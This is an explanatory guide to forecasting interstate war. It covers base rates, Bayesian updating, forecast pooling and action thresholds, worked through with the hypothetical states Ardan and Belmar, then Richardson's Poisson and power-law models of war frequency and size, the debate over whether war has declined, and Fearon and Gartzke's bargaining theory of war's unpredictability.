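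The 5 per cent escalation rate is the least reliable number in the table. Herlé's data for 1995 to 2014 imply a similar rate, with 46 wars among about 830 disputes between pairs of states, though both totals count a coalition war once for every pair involved. Disputes that lead into wars are also coded inconsistently. *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook* (Gibler and Miller, 2023) points out that COW lists a dispute between Germany and Belgium from November 1939 to the German invasion in May 1940 and also includes Belgium in the Second World War from August 1939, so the same events appear twice.

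The rate also depends on what the states are fighting over. In *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992*, Vasquez and Henehan (2001) compared disputes over territory with those over policies and regimes, and found that territorial disputes generally make war more likely. Reed and Chiba cite figures showing that over a quarter of disputes and over half of wars involve territorial claims. If those shares are taken as exactly a quarter and a half, about 10 per cent of territorial disputes become wars, compared with 3.3 per cent of others. One of Ardan and Belmar's three disputes was about land, which is close to the usual share, so the average rate is suitable for them. If all three had been about the border strip, their starting estimate would be about 1 per cent.

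Multiplying a dispute rate by an average escalation rate can misestimate the chance of war when a condition affects disputes and wars differently. Ray (2005), in *Constructing Multivariate Analyses (of Dangerous Dyads)*, describes Stuart Bremer's finding that alliances significantly reduced the chance of a dispute but had no effect on the chance of war. A forecaster who lowered the dispute rate for two allies but kept the average escalation rate of 5 per cent would underestimate their risk of war.

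### When the two states are already in a crisis

The 17 per cent in the table comes from the International Crisis Behavior project's figures for crises since 1945, as reported by Rao. The project counts a case as a crisis only if leaders saw a serious threat, had limited time to respond and faced a real possibility of fighting. That definition excludes most fishing incidents and explains why the rate is so much higher than for disputes. About a quarter of the crises involved no violence, a third led to minor clashes and another quarter to serious clashes.

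Rao's rates by type of crisis combine serious clashes with full-scale war. Full-scale wars made up about 40 per cent of that combined group (17/42). If the share was the same for every type, the chances of war are:

| How the crisis began | Serious clashes or war | Implied chance of full-scale war |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 61% | 25% |
| Non-violent military move | 19% | 8% |
| Verbal, political or economic act | 23% | 9% |

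It is a serious mistake to treat a crisis as certain to lead to war. Crises that began with mobilisations and shows of force were no more likely to escalate than those that began with words or sanctions. Even when leaders believed their state's existence was at stake, 31 per cent of crises ended without serious clashes.

### Step 3: Update with a warning

Ardan and Belmar are not yet in a crisis, so the starting estimate for war between them is 0.5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 199. Suppose Chadefaux's newspaper index, which had a likelihood ratio of about 4.4, flags Ardan. Multiplying the odds by 4.4 gives 4.4 to 199, a chance of 2.2 per cent. The index scores single countries, so the forecaster should check that the articles are about Ardan's quarrel with Belmar and not some other quarrel.

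If the index had stayed low, the estimate should have fallen from 0.5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. The index gave no warning before 30 per cent of large wars and in 84 per cent of peaceful cases, so the likelihood ratio for no warning is 0.30/0.84, or 0.36.

Now suppose that a count of hostile events, coded from the same newspapers, also gives a warning and also has a ratio of 4.4. Multiplying by both ratios would raise the chance of war to 8.9 per cent. But if a single border incident caused both warnings, the second adds almost nothing. The event count's additional ratio depends on how often it gives a warning in cases that the index has already flagged. If it does so in 90 per cent of those that end in war and 75 per cent of those that stay peaceful, the additional ratio is only 1.2, and the chance rises from 2.2 to 2.6 per cent.

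For the same reason, a forecaster who starts from the 8 per cent figure for crises that begin with a mobilisation should not then multiply it by 4.4, because newspapers report nearly every mobilisation.

### Step 4: Combine with an outside forecast

Suppose a prediction market puts the chance that either state will strike the other by 31 December at 40 per cent. A strike is not a war, so the forecaster has to convert the price. If a quarter of crises that begin with violence become full-scale wars, the market implies a 10 per cent chance of war. (This takes the price at face value, although prices for unlikely wars are probably somewhat too high.)

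The forecaster now has two estimates, 2.2 and 10 per cent. A plain average is 6.1 per cent. The main alternative is to average the log-odds:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = ½ ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] + ½ ln[p₂/(1 − p₂)]

The two log-odds are −3.81 and −2.20, and their mean of −3.00 converts to 4.7 per cent. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets this method as averaging the experts' evidence. The method gives very low forecasts a lot of influence. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) follows the convention that one forecast of zero makes the combined forecast zero unless another forecaster is certain of the event. Anyone combining war forecasts therefore needs to know whether a zero means that war is impossible or is a small probability rounded down.

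There is good evidence that combining forecasts helps, though little of it is about wars between states. In the most relevant result, Alur and colleagues combined their language-model system's forecasts with market prices and did better than the prices alone. There is less evidence for averaging the log-odds of forecasts instead of taking a plain average of their probabilities. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that log-odds averaging did not consistently do better. Log-odds averaging also lacks the plain average's guarantee of a Brier score at least as good as the mean score of the separate forecasts. If Ardan and Belmar went to war, the two forecasts would have a mean Brier score of 0.884, while the plain average would score 0.882 and the log-odds average 0.908. If they stayed at peace, the log-odds average would score best. The log-odds average is the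 better choice here if the true chance of war is below about 5.4 per cent.

Both kinds of average assume that the two forecasts rest on much the same information. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that if the evidence is independent and both forecasters started from the same base rate, the right method is to multiply the odds and divide once by the odds of the base rate. For Ardan and Belmar this gives

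(0.0221 × 0.111)/0.00503 = 0.49

or a 33 per cent chance of war. Forgetting to divide would count the low base rate twice and give 0.25 per cent, so two warnings would produce a forecast below the starting estimate.

If the traders know something the newspapers do not, the true chance of war is probably between 4.7 and 33 per cent. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, argue that a weighted average fails to combine the information that different forecasters hold, and that forecasters should move it further from the average outcome. A common version multiplies the average log-odds by a number above 1, which pushes every forecast below 50 per cent towards zero. A factor of 1.5 would cut 4.7 per cent to 1.1 per cent, although both sources had put the risk above the base rate. Multiplying the distance from the base rate, in log-odds, by the same factor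 gives 13 per cent instead. Since traders read the same newspapers, the forecaster here keeps 4.7 per cent.

With several statistical models, the forecaster can also estimate how much weight each deserves. *Improving Predictions Using Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging* presents a method that works roughly like a weighted average:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

The weights add up to 1 and depend on how well each model forecast a separate validation period. Herlé recommends the method for conflict between states, along with a forecasting competition to supply varied models. But only five wars might begin in a validation decade, so one lucky forecast could change the weights considerably. Equal weights are a sensible default unless one model is clearly bad.

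### Step 5: Choose a threshold for acting

Whether 4.7 per cent is high enough to act on depends on the threshold 1/(1 + C), where C is the cost of a missed war divided by the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a company has a factory and 200 foreign staff in Belmar. Moving the staff out until the end of the year would cost $3 million and, if war came, would avoid $80 million in losses, including the value the company puts on their safety. A false alarm costs $3 million and a missed war costs $77 million, the $80 million minus the cost of moving. C is therefore 77/3, or about 26, and the threshold is 3.75 per cent. It can be calculated in the same way for other measures:

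| Measure | Cost | Loss avoided in a war | Threshold | Worth doing at 4.7%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve transport and housing | $0.1 million | $10 million | 1% | Yes |
| Move staff out | $3 million | $80 million | 3.75% | Yes |
| Close the factory | $30 million | $90 million | 33% | No |

The company would have kept its staff in Belmar if it had relied on the forecaster's own estimate of 2.2 per cent. Checking only whether each forecast was above or below 50 per cent would have hidden this difference, and Tammet and colleagues object to judging methods at that threshold for the same reason. The cost and the probability must also cover the same period, so a year's risk should not be compared with the cost of a three-month evacuation.

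If the chance of war is 4.7 per cent, about 95 in 100 such evacuations will turn out to have been unnecessary. The company should tell its staff this beforehand, or they may be unwilling to leave the next time. A government must also consider that some precautions, such as calling up reservists, can make war more likely.

### Step 6: Record the forecast and revise it

The forecaster should record the date, the exact question, the reference class, each likelihood ratio, the outside forecast and the final probability. If the forecast later looks wrong, the forecaster can use this record to tell whether the error came from the base rate or the update. The record should also include pairs of states that seemed safe, because the forecaster cannot count missed wars from the alarming cases alone.

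If the risk of war is the same every day, a 4.7 per cent chance for the year falls to 2.4 per cent after six months without war and 0.4 per cent after eleven. But the risk may be uneven. If Ardan and Belmar's fishing treaty expires on 1 October, and three-quarters of the year's risk comes after that date with the rest spread evenly before it, six months without war should lower the estimate only to about 3.9 per cent.

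New events may require a new reference class. If Ardan shelled a Belmar border post in August and a serious crisis began, the forecaster should start again from the 25 per cent rate for crises that begin with violence, instead of multiplying July's figure by another ratio. That rate has no time limit, so if the shelling happened in late December, part of the risk would fall in 2028 and the forecast for 2027 should be lower than 25 per cent.

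## Forecasting how often wars start and how large they become

The record of past wars gives a usable estimate of how long it will take for ten more to start and how many of those will be very large, though nobody can name the states that will fight them. These forecasts assume that two regularities Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the 1940s still hold.

### Richardson's two regularities

Richardson's first claim is that wars begin at random but at a constant average rate, a pattern called a Poisson process. If the rate is λ wars a year, the chance of exactly *k* new wars in *t* years is

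P(k) = (λt)^k e^(−λt) / k!

The second claim is that the sizes of wars follow a power law. Above some minimum size x₀, the probability density for a war with x battle deaths is

p(x) = [(α − 1)/x₀] (x/x₀)^(−α)

so the chance that such a war kills at least x is (x/x₀)^(−(α − 1)). A smaller exponent α means a larger share of huge wars.

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested both claims on the 95 interstate wars in the COW data that began between 1823 and 2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, so λ is 0.524. The chance of at least one new war in a given year is therefore

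1 − e^(−0.524) = 0.41

or 41 per cent. A decade should bring about five new wars, and the formula gives a 93 per cent chance of between two and nine. (Clauset also fitted the gaps of a year or more and got q = 0.428. If q is the yearly chance of a new war, this agrees well with 41 per cent. If it is the decay rate in the formula Clauset prints, the chance is only 35 per cent.)

The constant rate narrowly passed Clauset's test, with a p-value of 0.13. Researchers who use this kind of test usually reject a model at 0.1 or below. The longest gap between wars was 18 years, which a Poisson process with this rate would produce in only about one history in a hundred. Wars have also become somewhat more frequent. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, count 38 of the COW wars since 1946, or one every year and a half, compared with one every 2.2 years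 before then. There are many more states now, so this doesn't mean the average state has become more warlike. But someone forecasting for the whole world could reasonably use the later rate, which raises the chance of a new war in a given year to 48 per cent.

The Poisson model applies to the world as a whole, not to a particular pair of states. Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval*, measured 2,369 gaps between successive conflicts in the same pair from 1816 to 2014, counting disputes as well as wars. Gaps of between about 250 days and 55 years followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.3. These figures imply that a pair has a 27 per cent chance of another conflict in the next year after one year of peace, and a 7 per cent chance after ten. Both percentages are too high for general use because the data include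 only pairs that fought again, but they still suggest that the risk falls the longer a pair stays at peace. This decline is compatible with a constant worldwide rate, because onsets from many unrelated pairs look random when combined, even if each pair has its own pattern.

The power law did better than the Poisson process in Clauset's tests, with a p-value of 0.78. It fits only the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, and the best estimate of the exponent is 1.53. The chance that a war above this cut-off kills at least a million people in battle is

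(1,000,000/7,061)^(−0.53) = 0.072

or about 7 per cent. Moving the exponent up or down by its standard error of 0.07 gives anything from 5 to 10 per cent. For a new war of unknown size, the forecaster also has to multiply by the share of wars that reach the cut-off, 51/95, which gives 3.9 per cent. At 0.524 wars a year, that is one war with a million battle deaths every 49 years, or an 18 per cent chance of at least one starting in the next ten.

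The same arithmetic gives a 37 per cent chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War, which killed 16.6 million people in battle by COW's count. Clauset's own estimate is 43 per cent, mainly because it averages over many plausible versions of the model, and a lower exponent raises the risk more than an equally plausible higher one reduces it.

### Why the average size is a poor forecast

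The median interstate war in the COW data killed 7,900 people in battle. The Second World War alone raises the average for the 95 wars by 175,000, which is 22 times the median. A forecast based on the average in 1938 would have been far too low a few years later, and today's average would be far too high for almost every new war.

More data would not solve this. When the exponent of a power law is 2 or less, its mean is infinite, so the average of a growing sample never settles down. It drifts for decades and then jumps when a huge war arrives. Real wars cannot be infinitely large, but putting a ceiling on them only moves the difficulty, because the average then depends on the ceiling. With Clauset's exponent and cut-off, the averages are:

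| Largest war considered possible (battle deaths) | Average war above the cut-off |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 240,000 |
| 100 million | 710,000 |
| 1 billion | 2.1 million |

Each tenfold rise in the ceiling roughly triples the average, and the historical record cannot show where the ceiling should be.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used the world's population as the ceiling. They studied 565 conflicts since the year 1 that killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians. Their list is much broader than COW's, with civil wars and the mass killings of Stalin and Mao. They scaled each death toll Y to the population of 2015 and then transformed it:

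Z = L − H ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)]

Here H is the world population of 7.2 billion and L is the smallest toll included. Z is almost the same as Y for ordinary wars, but Z goes to infinity as Y approaches H. They could therefore fit a standard model of extreme events, which has no upper limit, to Z and then convert the result back to Y. For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths in 2015 terms, the resulting "shadow mean" was 36.9 million deaths, about twice the 17.7 million average of the recorded events.

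The shadow mean is a good warning that the record probably understates the average death toll of wars. It is much weaker as a forecast, because it assumes that the pattern among recorded wars continues up to a war that kills everyone. Cirillo and Taleb show that their estimate of the tail hardly changes when they drop or alter some of the historical figures. This is reassuring about errors in the data, but resampling cannot test the estimate for wars larger than any on record.

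Percentiles are more useful. Under Clauset's model, half of the wars above the cut-off kill fewer than about 26,000 people in battle, and one in ten kills more than 540,000. Neither figure depends on how large the worst possible war could be.

### Has war declined?

All these calculations use wars from the nineteenth century to forecast wars in the twenty-first. If wars have become rarer or smaller since 1945, the forecasts are too pessimistic.

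Steven Pinker made the best-known case for a decline in war in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). *Fooled by Belligerence*, his reply to an earlier essay by Taleb, restates the part about large wars. Wars among great powers and developed states nearly disappeared after 1945, a change known as the "Long Peace". Pinker doubts that this was luck, because so much else changed at the same time. States almost stopped conquering territory, armies relied less on conscription, military spending fell as a share of GDP, and developed states stopped planning for war with each other. Scholars had noticed many of these changes decades earlier, so the argument was not simply invented to explain a long run of luck after the fact.

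Pinker also says that he does not claim in the book that a major war is impossible, and he agrees with Taleb that nobody can put a single number on the expected damage from all future wars. War could have become less likely while the worst possible war became more destructive.

Cirillo and Taleb reply that the peace is too short to show anything. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came on average 93 years apart in their data, so sixty years without one would happen by chance about half the time. The average gap falls to 35 years if they scale past tolls up to today's population, and the chance of sixty quiet years is then 18 per cent. They also found no trend in the number of conflicts since 1500. (They say this test covered conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths, but it apparently used smaller ones too, since they count 504 events since 1500 and only 331 above that threshold in the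 whole dataset.)

This is a fair reply to anyone who infers a trend from the quiet years alone, but a weaker one to Pinker, whose claim is about wars between great powers and between developed states. A list made up mostly of other kinds of violence could show no trend even if France and Germany had become certain never to fight again.

Clauset's test is closer to the point because it uses only wars between states. It defines a large war as one in the top quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths:

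| Period | Large wars begun | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Clauset kept the real starting dates and gave each of the 95 wars a size drawn at random from the whole list. In 62 per cent of these simulated histories, there was a 64-year stretch with five or fewer large wars. Clauset then projected the post-war rate of large wars forward. At that rate, the peace would have to last about another 100 years to become statistically distinguishable from luck. Even if no large war had begun after 2003, it would take only a few decades less.

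The 62 per cent is the chance of such a quiet stretch at any time in the period. If someone had named 1940 as the turning point in advance, the relevant figure would be about 5 per cent. That is the chance of five or fewer large wars among the roughly 40 from 1940 to 2003, if each had a one in four chance of being large. But nobody did, and a period that starts just after the outbreak of the deadliest war on record is likely to look peaceful by comparison. The strength of the evidence for a change therefore probably lies between what the two figures suggest.

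Other statisticians have looked for when the sizes of wars changed. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled all the battle-death totals instead of only the largest, and found that 1950 was the most likely date for a shift to smaller wars. An earlier version of the analysis gave 1965, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, found changes as early as the first half of the nineteenth century, and the University of York's *Study settles the score on whether the modern world is less violent* (2020) reports that their analysis also shows a more peaceful world in the previous 30 years. These studies make a constant distribution of sizes less plausible, but the estimated turning point moved by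 fifteen years between two versions of the same analysis, so forecasters should be wary of relying on it.

Some of the disagreement is about how to measure war. Pinker often divides deaths by the world's population, which has grown so much that almost any steady series of deaths appears to fall. Clauset objects that this treats every person on Earth as equally likely to contribute to a war, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. The absolute count is the right measure for forecasting the number of deaths, while deaths per head are more relevant to estimating an average person's risk of dying in a war.

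### Braumoeller on escalation

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller took the pessimistic side in *Only the Dead* (2019). According to the Mershon Center at Ohio State University, he found no downward trend in the frequency or deadliness of war over the past 200 years, although fewer conflicts began after the Cold War ended. The rate at which states start conflicts also depends strongly on the international order of the time, according to the project page *Trends in International Warfare*. If so, Richardson's constant rate is only an average over different orders, and a forecaster who expects the present order to break down should use a higher rate.

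Braumoeller was most worried about escalation. The Modern War Institute at West Point quotes him as saying that war has "vastly more escalatory potential than most people realize". Under a power law with Clauset's exponent, a war that has just reached a given size has a 30 per cent chance (10^(−0.53)) of growing to at least ten times that size, whether it has caused 10,000 deaths or 100,000. The chance is lower if the fighting has since died down.

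His case that wars are as deadly as ever has had a mixed reception. A review in the *Journal of Peace Research*, available from PRIO, accepts that states have not steadily become less likely to start conflicts, but calls the argument about war sizes "weak and confused". Braumoeller compared the exponents for earlier and later wars and found no statistically significant difference, but with so few wars the test could miss a large change. If the 51 wars above Clauset's cut-off were split evenly between two periods and the exponent rose from 1.40 to 1.68, the chance that a given war killed at least a million people would fall from 14 to 3.4 per cent, yet the difference between the exponents would not be statistically significant. *Is War Less Deadly?* points out that the comparison also assumes that war sizes follow a power law, and other heavy-tailed curves can fit them about as well.

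### The dispute after 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is hard to reconcile with Pinker's claim that conquest had nearly vanished. It hasn't ended the Long Peace in the narrow sense, because the great powers have not fought each other directly. The war is large by Clauset's definition, since deaths in 2025 alone were more than three times the minimum he sets.

One war hardly changes the statistics, however. If it is the only large interstate war to have begun since 2003, there have been six since 1940, or one every 14.5 years. That is slightly more peaceful than the trend Clauset projected. A constant rate would have produced about three large wars between 2004 and 2026, but there would be one or none 19 per cent of the time by chance. Recent totals for all armed conflict, such as the roughly 244,600 deaths Bartlett reports for 2025, do not show whether the rate has changed either, because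 they include civil wars.

The two views give moderately different forecasts. At the average rate since 1823, the chance that at least one large war begins in the next ten years is 73 per cent. At the rate for 1940 to 2003, it is 54 per cent. A forecaster who is unsure which rate to use can average the two results to get about 64 per cent. Pinker's evidence matters more for forecasts about particular pairs of states. It is a strong reason to put the risk of war between France and Germany far below its historical rate, but a weak reason to lower the worldwide figure, because wars elsewhere may have replaced those among the great powers. Clauset suggests this as one reason the overall pattern looks so stable.

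### Can the size of a war be forecast when it starts?

The power law describes the distribution of sizes across wars in general. To forecast the size of a particular war, a forecaster needs early evidence of whether it will become large.

A recent attempt to find such signs had little success, though it covered only Africa and mostly violence within states. In *Data-driven conflict classification exposes weak predictive indicators*, Kushwaha, Oh and colleagues (2025) grouped events in ACLED's data into chains of related violence. As their preprint, *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction*, explains, they linked events that were close in time and place if violence in one area helped to predict violence in the next, which produced 5,659 chains. They described each chain with 22 datasets on climate, geography, infrastructure, the economy and population, and an algorithm sorted the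 chains into three types: major unrest, local conflict, and sporadic or spillover events.

Knowing a conflict's type gave almost no information about its size, whether measured by deaths, duration or area. The uncertainty about whether a conflict would be small, medium or large was about 1.3 bits (a coin toss has one bit), and knowing the type removed less than 0.1 of a bit. A random forest that used the background data directly did only a little better. These results are more discouraging because the background data described conditions throughout each conflict, including information a forecaster would not have at the start.

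Two claims in the preprint by Kushwaha and colleagues are too strong. Knowing a conflict's type cannot increase the uncertainty about its size, although the preprint's title says that common indicators "hurt" prediction. The random forest did usually become less accurate when they trained it on each type separately, possibly because each version had fewer cases to learn from. They also write that labelling a conflict as a civil or interstate war gives no useful information about its eventual size, but they tested their own three types, not those labels. The labels do help. In the COW data since 1946, the average interstate war killed 4.5 times as many people in battle as the average civil war.

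The opening events of a war might predict its final size better than the conditions around it, but the evidence is mixed. *A scaling theory of armed conflict avalanches* (2020), an earlier study of conflict chains in Africa, found that a conflict's intensity was correlated over time and suggested that its final size might be predictable at the onset. However, Clauset and colleagues found that large wars become large by escalating. They do not usually begin with unusually intense fighting, nor are they unusually long, since duration explains only about 15 per cent of the variation in size.

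Clauset and colleagues modelled escalation by multiplying each year's battle deaths by a random factor to get the next year's:

xₜ₊₁ = rₜxₜ

Clauset and colleagues took the factors by which a war's intensity changes from year to year from real wars between 1946 and 2008. In any year, a war had about a 10 per cent chance of at least doubling in intensity and a 1 per cent chance of growing tenfold or more, and falls of the same proportions were about as likely. Very intense civil wars tended to calm down, but interstate wars showed no such tendency. The finding for interstate wars rests on only 97 yearly changes in 18 wars. These were too few to build a separate model, so the researchers adapted the one for civil wars. They made the first year twenty times as deadly and, in the version that fitted best, let the fighting escalate twice a year. The adapted model reproduced the sizes of the 95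 COW wars well, but they had tried several versions against those same wars, so the fit is not an out-of-sample test.

Their actual forecasts covered only civil wars. For imagined civil wars in the United States, China, India and Nigeria, most of the simulated totals fell between 1,000 and 1,000,000 battle deaths. A range that wide is probably realistic, but it would give little help in deciding how many hospital beds to prepare.

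Forecasting one more year of a war already under way is easier. If the yearly factors also apply to wars between states, there is about an 80 per cent chance that next year's deaths will be between half and double this year's. For Russia and Ukraine, Uppsala's count of at least 94,700 deaths in 2025 gives a range of roughly 47,000 to 190,000 for 2026. According to PRIO, VIEWS forecast only about 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine for 2026. VIEWS may have started from lower preliminary counts or allowed for a ceasefire. Uppsala's figures for 2026 will show which forecast was closer, but one year is not enough to judge which method is better.

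## Whether some wars cannot be forecast at all

When commentators say that nobody could have forecast an unexpected war, they may mean that forecasters misread the evidence, that the decisive evidence was secret, or that the outcome was still undecided. Only in the last case was the uncertainty irreducible, meaning that no better data or model could have removed it at the time. Mittermaier and colleagues similarly trace the uncertainty in conflict forecasts to two sources, the limits of the data and the nature of violent conflict.

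The political scientist Erik Gartzke made the best-known argument that war is unpredictable in principle. He built it on a puzzle that James Fearon had set out four years earlier.

### Fearon's puzzle

War is costly, so whatever settlement two states reach by fighting, both would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what stops them. Suppose two states dispute $100, each has an even chance of winning it all in a war, and fighting costs each side $20. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, and both prefer any split that gives them more than that. In general, if the prize is worth 1, state A wins with probability p, and war costs the two sides a and b, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share x where

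p − a < x < p + b

This range is a + b wide whatever the value of p, so a settlement that both sides prefer exists even when one is far stronger.

Many familiar accounts of war don't explain why states would choose an option that harms them both. The lack of a world government, for instance, explains only why nothing stops them from fighting. Fearon finds two explanations that work for rational states. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has a reason to bluff. The second is a commitment problem, in which a good settlement exists but one side would later have a reason to break it. He also considers disputes over something indivisible, such as who sits on a throne, but finds this explanation less convincing because states can usually add side payments.

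### Gartzke's argument

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, takes private information to be the main cause of war between rational states. His title refers to the part of an outcome that the predictors in a statistical model leave unexplained. The argument has four steps:

1. War is costly, so there is a settlement that both states prefer to it.
2. Rational states miss that settlement because each has private information and a reason to bluff.
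3. The rivals can see whatever outsiders can see, and they allow for it when they bargain. It therefore affects the terms of a settlement, not whether they reach one.
4. What decides between war and settlement must be something that the rivals could not see beforehand, and outsiders could not see it either.

Most of the argument depends on the third step. If one state buys 500 tanks and both sides know it, the other state lowers its demands, and the tanks change the split without causing a war. Gartzke compares this to a poker game in which every player always holds the same cards. Once the players learned each other's cards, those with weaker hands would fold and nobody would bet. He also compares it to a stock market, where prices already reflect what traders know and only unexpected news moves them.

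Gartzke concludes that researchers may become good at forecasting crises, but that their forecasts of which crises become wars will do "little better than the naive predictions of random chance". By chance he means that roughly half of these crises would end in war. He reasons that if states in a crisis fought more often than that, some of them would be consistently underestimating their opponents and would do better to demand less.

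Even on this view, forecasters can rule out the many pairs of states that have no quarrel or no means of fighting. They can also look for pairs that are good at showing resolve without fighting, since those pairs should go to war less often.

### The correction of 2003

Gartzke used the $100 example to try to prove the figure of one half. State A knows that war would cost it $20, but knows only that B's cost is between zero and some upper limit, say $50, with every value equally likely. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights. In Gartzke's solution, A demands $75, the most that a B with the average cost would accept. That leaves B with $25, which is better than war only if B's cost is above $25, so B fights in half of all cases.

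Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, showed that this was a mistake. A rational A would demand less, because a refusal costs A $20 too. If A demands 50 + x, B refuses whenever its cost is below x, which has a chance of x/50. A's expected payoff is

U(x) = (x/50) × 30 + (1 − x/50)(50 + x)

This is largest when x is 15. A therefore demands $65 and the chance of war is 30 per cent. A can expect $54.50 on average, compared with $52.50 from demanding $75. If A's cost is a and the upper limit on B's cost is C, the chance of war is

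P = ½ − a/(2C)

as long as a is less than C. With C at $50, the results are:

| A's cost of war | A's best demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $75 | 50% |
| $10 | $70 | 40% |
| $20 | $65 | 30% |
| $40 | $55 | 10% |
| $50 | $50 | 0% |

A still cannot tell which Bs will refuse, so that part of the argument holds. But some crises are now more dangerous than others, for reasons that outsiders may be able to observe. Suppose A's cost is $10 in half of all crises and $40 in the other half. A forecaster who can tell the two groups apart will give them a 40 and 10 per cent chance of war, respectively. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, with a ROC area of 0.70 and a Brier skill of 12 per cent. Nobody could do better in this example without knowing B's secrets, so the limit on accuracy is low, though well above guessing.

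Coletta and Gartzke were more pessimistic about testing the theory. Researchers cannot measure the costs of war well, so they do not know what share of crises should end in war if the theory is right. This is less of a problem for forecasters, who can use the share of past crises that ended in war.

Past crises also suggest that war is not a coin toss, since only 17 per cent of those since 1945 became full-scale wars. According to Rao, 69 per cent of crises in which leaders saw a threat to their state's existence involved serious clashes or war, compared with 37 per cent of less grave crises. Hindsight may explain some of this gap. Gartzke warns that researchers who know that a state fought may infer that its resolve was strong. They could misjudge the stakes in the same way.

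### Commitment problems, misjudgement and spies

Gartzke's second premise is that rational states fail to settle because of private information. But commitment problems can cause war even when neither side has private information. Suppose states A and B have $100 to divide this year and another $100 next year, and a war decides who gets everything that is left. A's chance of winning is 90 per cent now but will be 10 per cent next year, because B is arming. Both states know all of this.

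Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 200 − 20 = $160 to A. If A waits, it can get at most $130, with $100 this year and only $30 next year, because B could by then expect 0.9 × 100 − 20 = $70 from a war. A therefore attacks. B expects nothing from a war now, so both would have preferred a deal that gave A $165 over the two years and B $35. But A cannot trust B to hand over $65 next year, when B will be stronger. A forecaster who knew these numbers could be certain of war, and some of the facts behind them, such as the growth of B's army, are often public.

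Gartzke replies that a commitment problem does not explain why such a war would ever end. If fighting can solve the problem, states that foresee the solution could adopt it without fighting. If nothing can solve it, they would have to fight until one side collapsed, and that prospect would usually deter them. He therefore expects such wars to be rare and very costly. He adds that B could pay A in advance, although in the example B would have to give A all of this year's $100 and find at least $30 more.

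This is the weakest part of Gartzke's case. Fighting can remove a commitment problem that no agreement could. Bombing, for example, can destroy a weapons programme in days, whereas a government that promises to dismantle one can change its mind. Such wars may not be rare, either. Gartzke himself repeats the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

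Gartzke also assumes that leaders' beliefs are right on average. Suppose A thinks B's cost could be as high as $50 when the true limit is $30. A demands $65, and the chance of war is 15/30, or 50 per cent. With correct beliefs, A would demand $55 and the chance would be 17 per cent. An outsider who knew that A was prone to overconfidence could tell that war was more likely than A believed. *One without the Other?* (Gleditsch 2022) cites research by Dominic Johnson suggesting that overconfidence makes such mistakes more likely.

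Leaders may also benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens bear the burden. Fearon left this out of his theory, although he thought it very important in practice. Outsiders can sometimes see that a leader has such a motive.

The argument's final step is also unjustified, because others may be able to see what the rivals cannot. In the $100 example, B knows its own cost, so a third state could forecast the war with certainty if it had a spy in B's cabinet and knew what A was about to demand. If it told A, A would lower the demand and avoid the war, so the forecast would be right only while it stayed secret.

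The example also goes straight from a refused demand to war, whereas real armies take weeks to assemble. During those weeks, a third state can discover the decision to attack. American intelligence had Russia's plan to invade Ukraine more than ten weeks in advance, while the Ukrainian government publicly played down the danger. Gartzke accepts that researchers with access to the states' private information might be able to predict wars. His argument therefore limits what the rivals and the public can forecast. The uncertainty is irreducible for everyone only if the leaders themselves do not yet know what they will do.

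### Secrecy, warnings and a changing world

Attackers hide their preparations, or repeat them until they are only weak evidence of an attack. If a state holds nineteen large exercises near a border and attacks under cover of the twentieth, an observer who sees only troops gathering has no reason to put the chance of an attack above about 5 per cent on any one occasion. Better intelligence could remove this uncertainty, but most forecasters will never have access to it.

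A forecast can also be wrong because people act on it. Suppose the chance of war is 40 per cent if nobody intervenes, but mediators will step in and cut it to 10 per cent if a public forecast reaches 30 per cent. Any forecast of 30 per cent or more then lowers the true chance to 10 per cent, while any lower forecast leaves it at 40 per cent, so whatever single number the forecaster publishes will be wrong.

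If governments respond gradually, there can be a correct number. Suppose each percentage point in the forecast lowers the chance of war by half a point, starting from 40 per cent. The forecast f is then correct when

f = 40 − f/2

which gives 26.7 per cent. In the case of the mediators, the forecaster can solve the problem by publishing two numbers, 40 per cent if nobody intervenes and 10 per cent if the mediators do. Gleditsch similarly suggests that forecasters build policy decisions into their scenarios instead of treating human choice as a reason to give up.

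Successful prevention also makes forecasters look worse than they are. Suppose ten wars are coming, forecasters warn of six, and diplomats prevent three of those six. Seven wars happen, and the forecasters warned of three of them. Their measured recall is 43 per cent when it should be 60 per cent, and three correct warnings are counted as false alarms. Nobody knows how large this effect is in practice, because prevented wars do not appear in the data.

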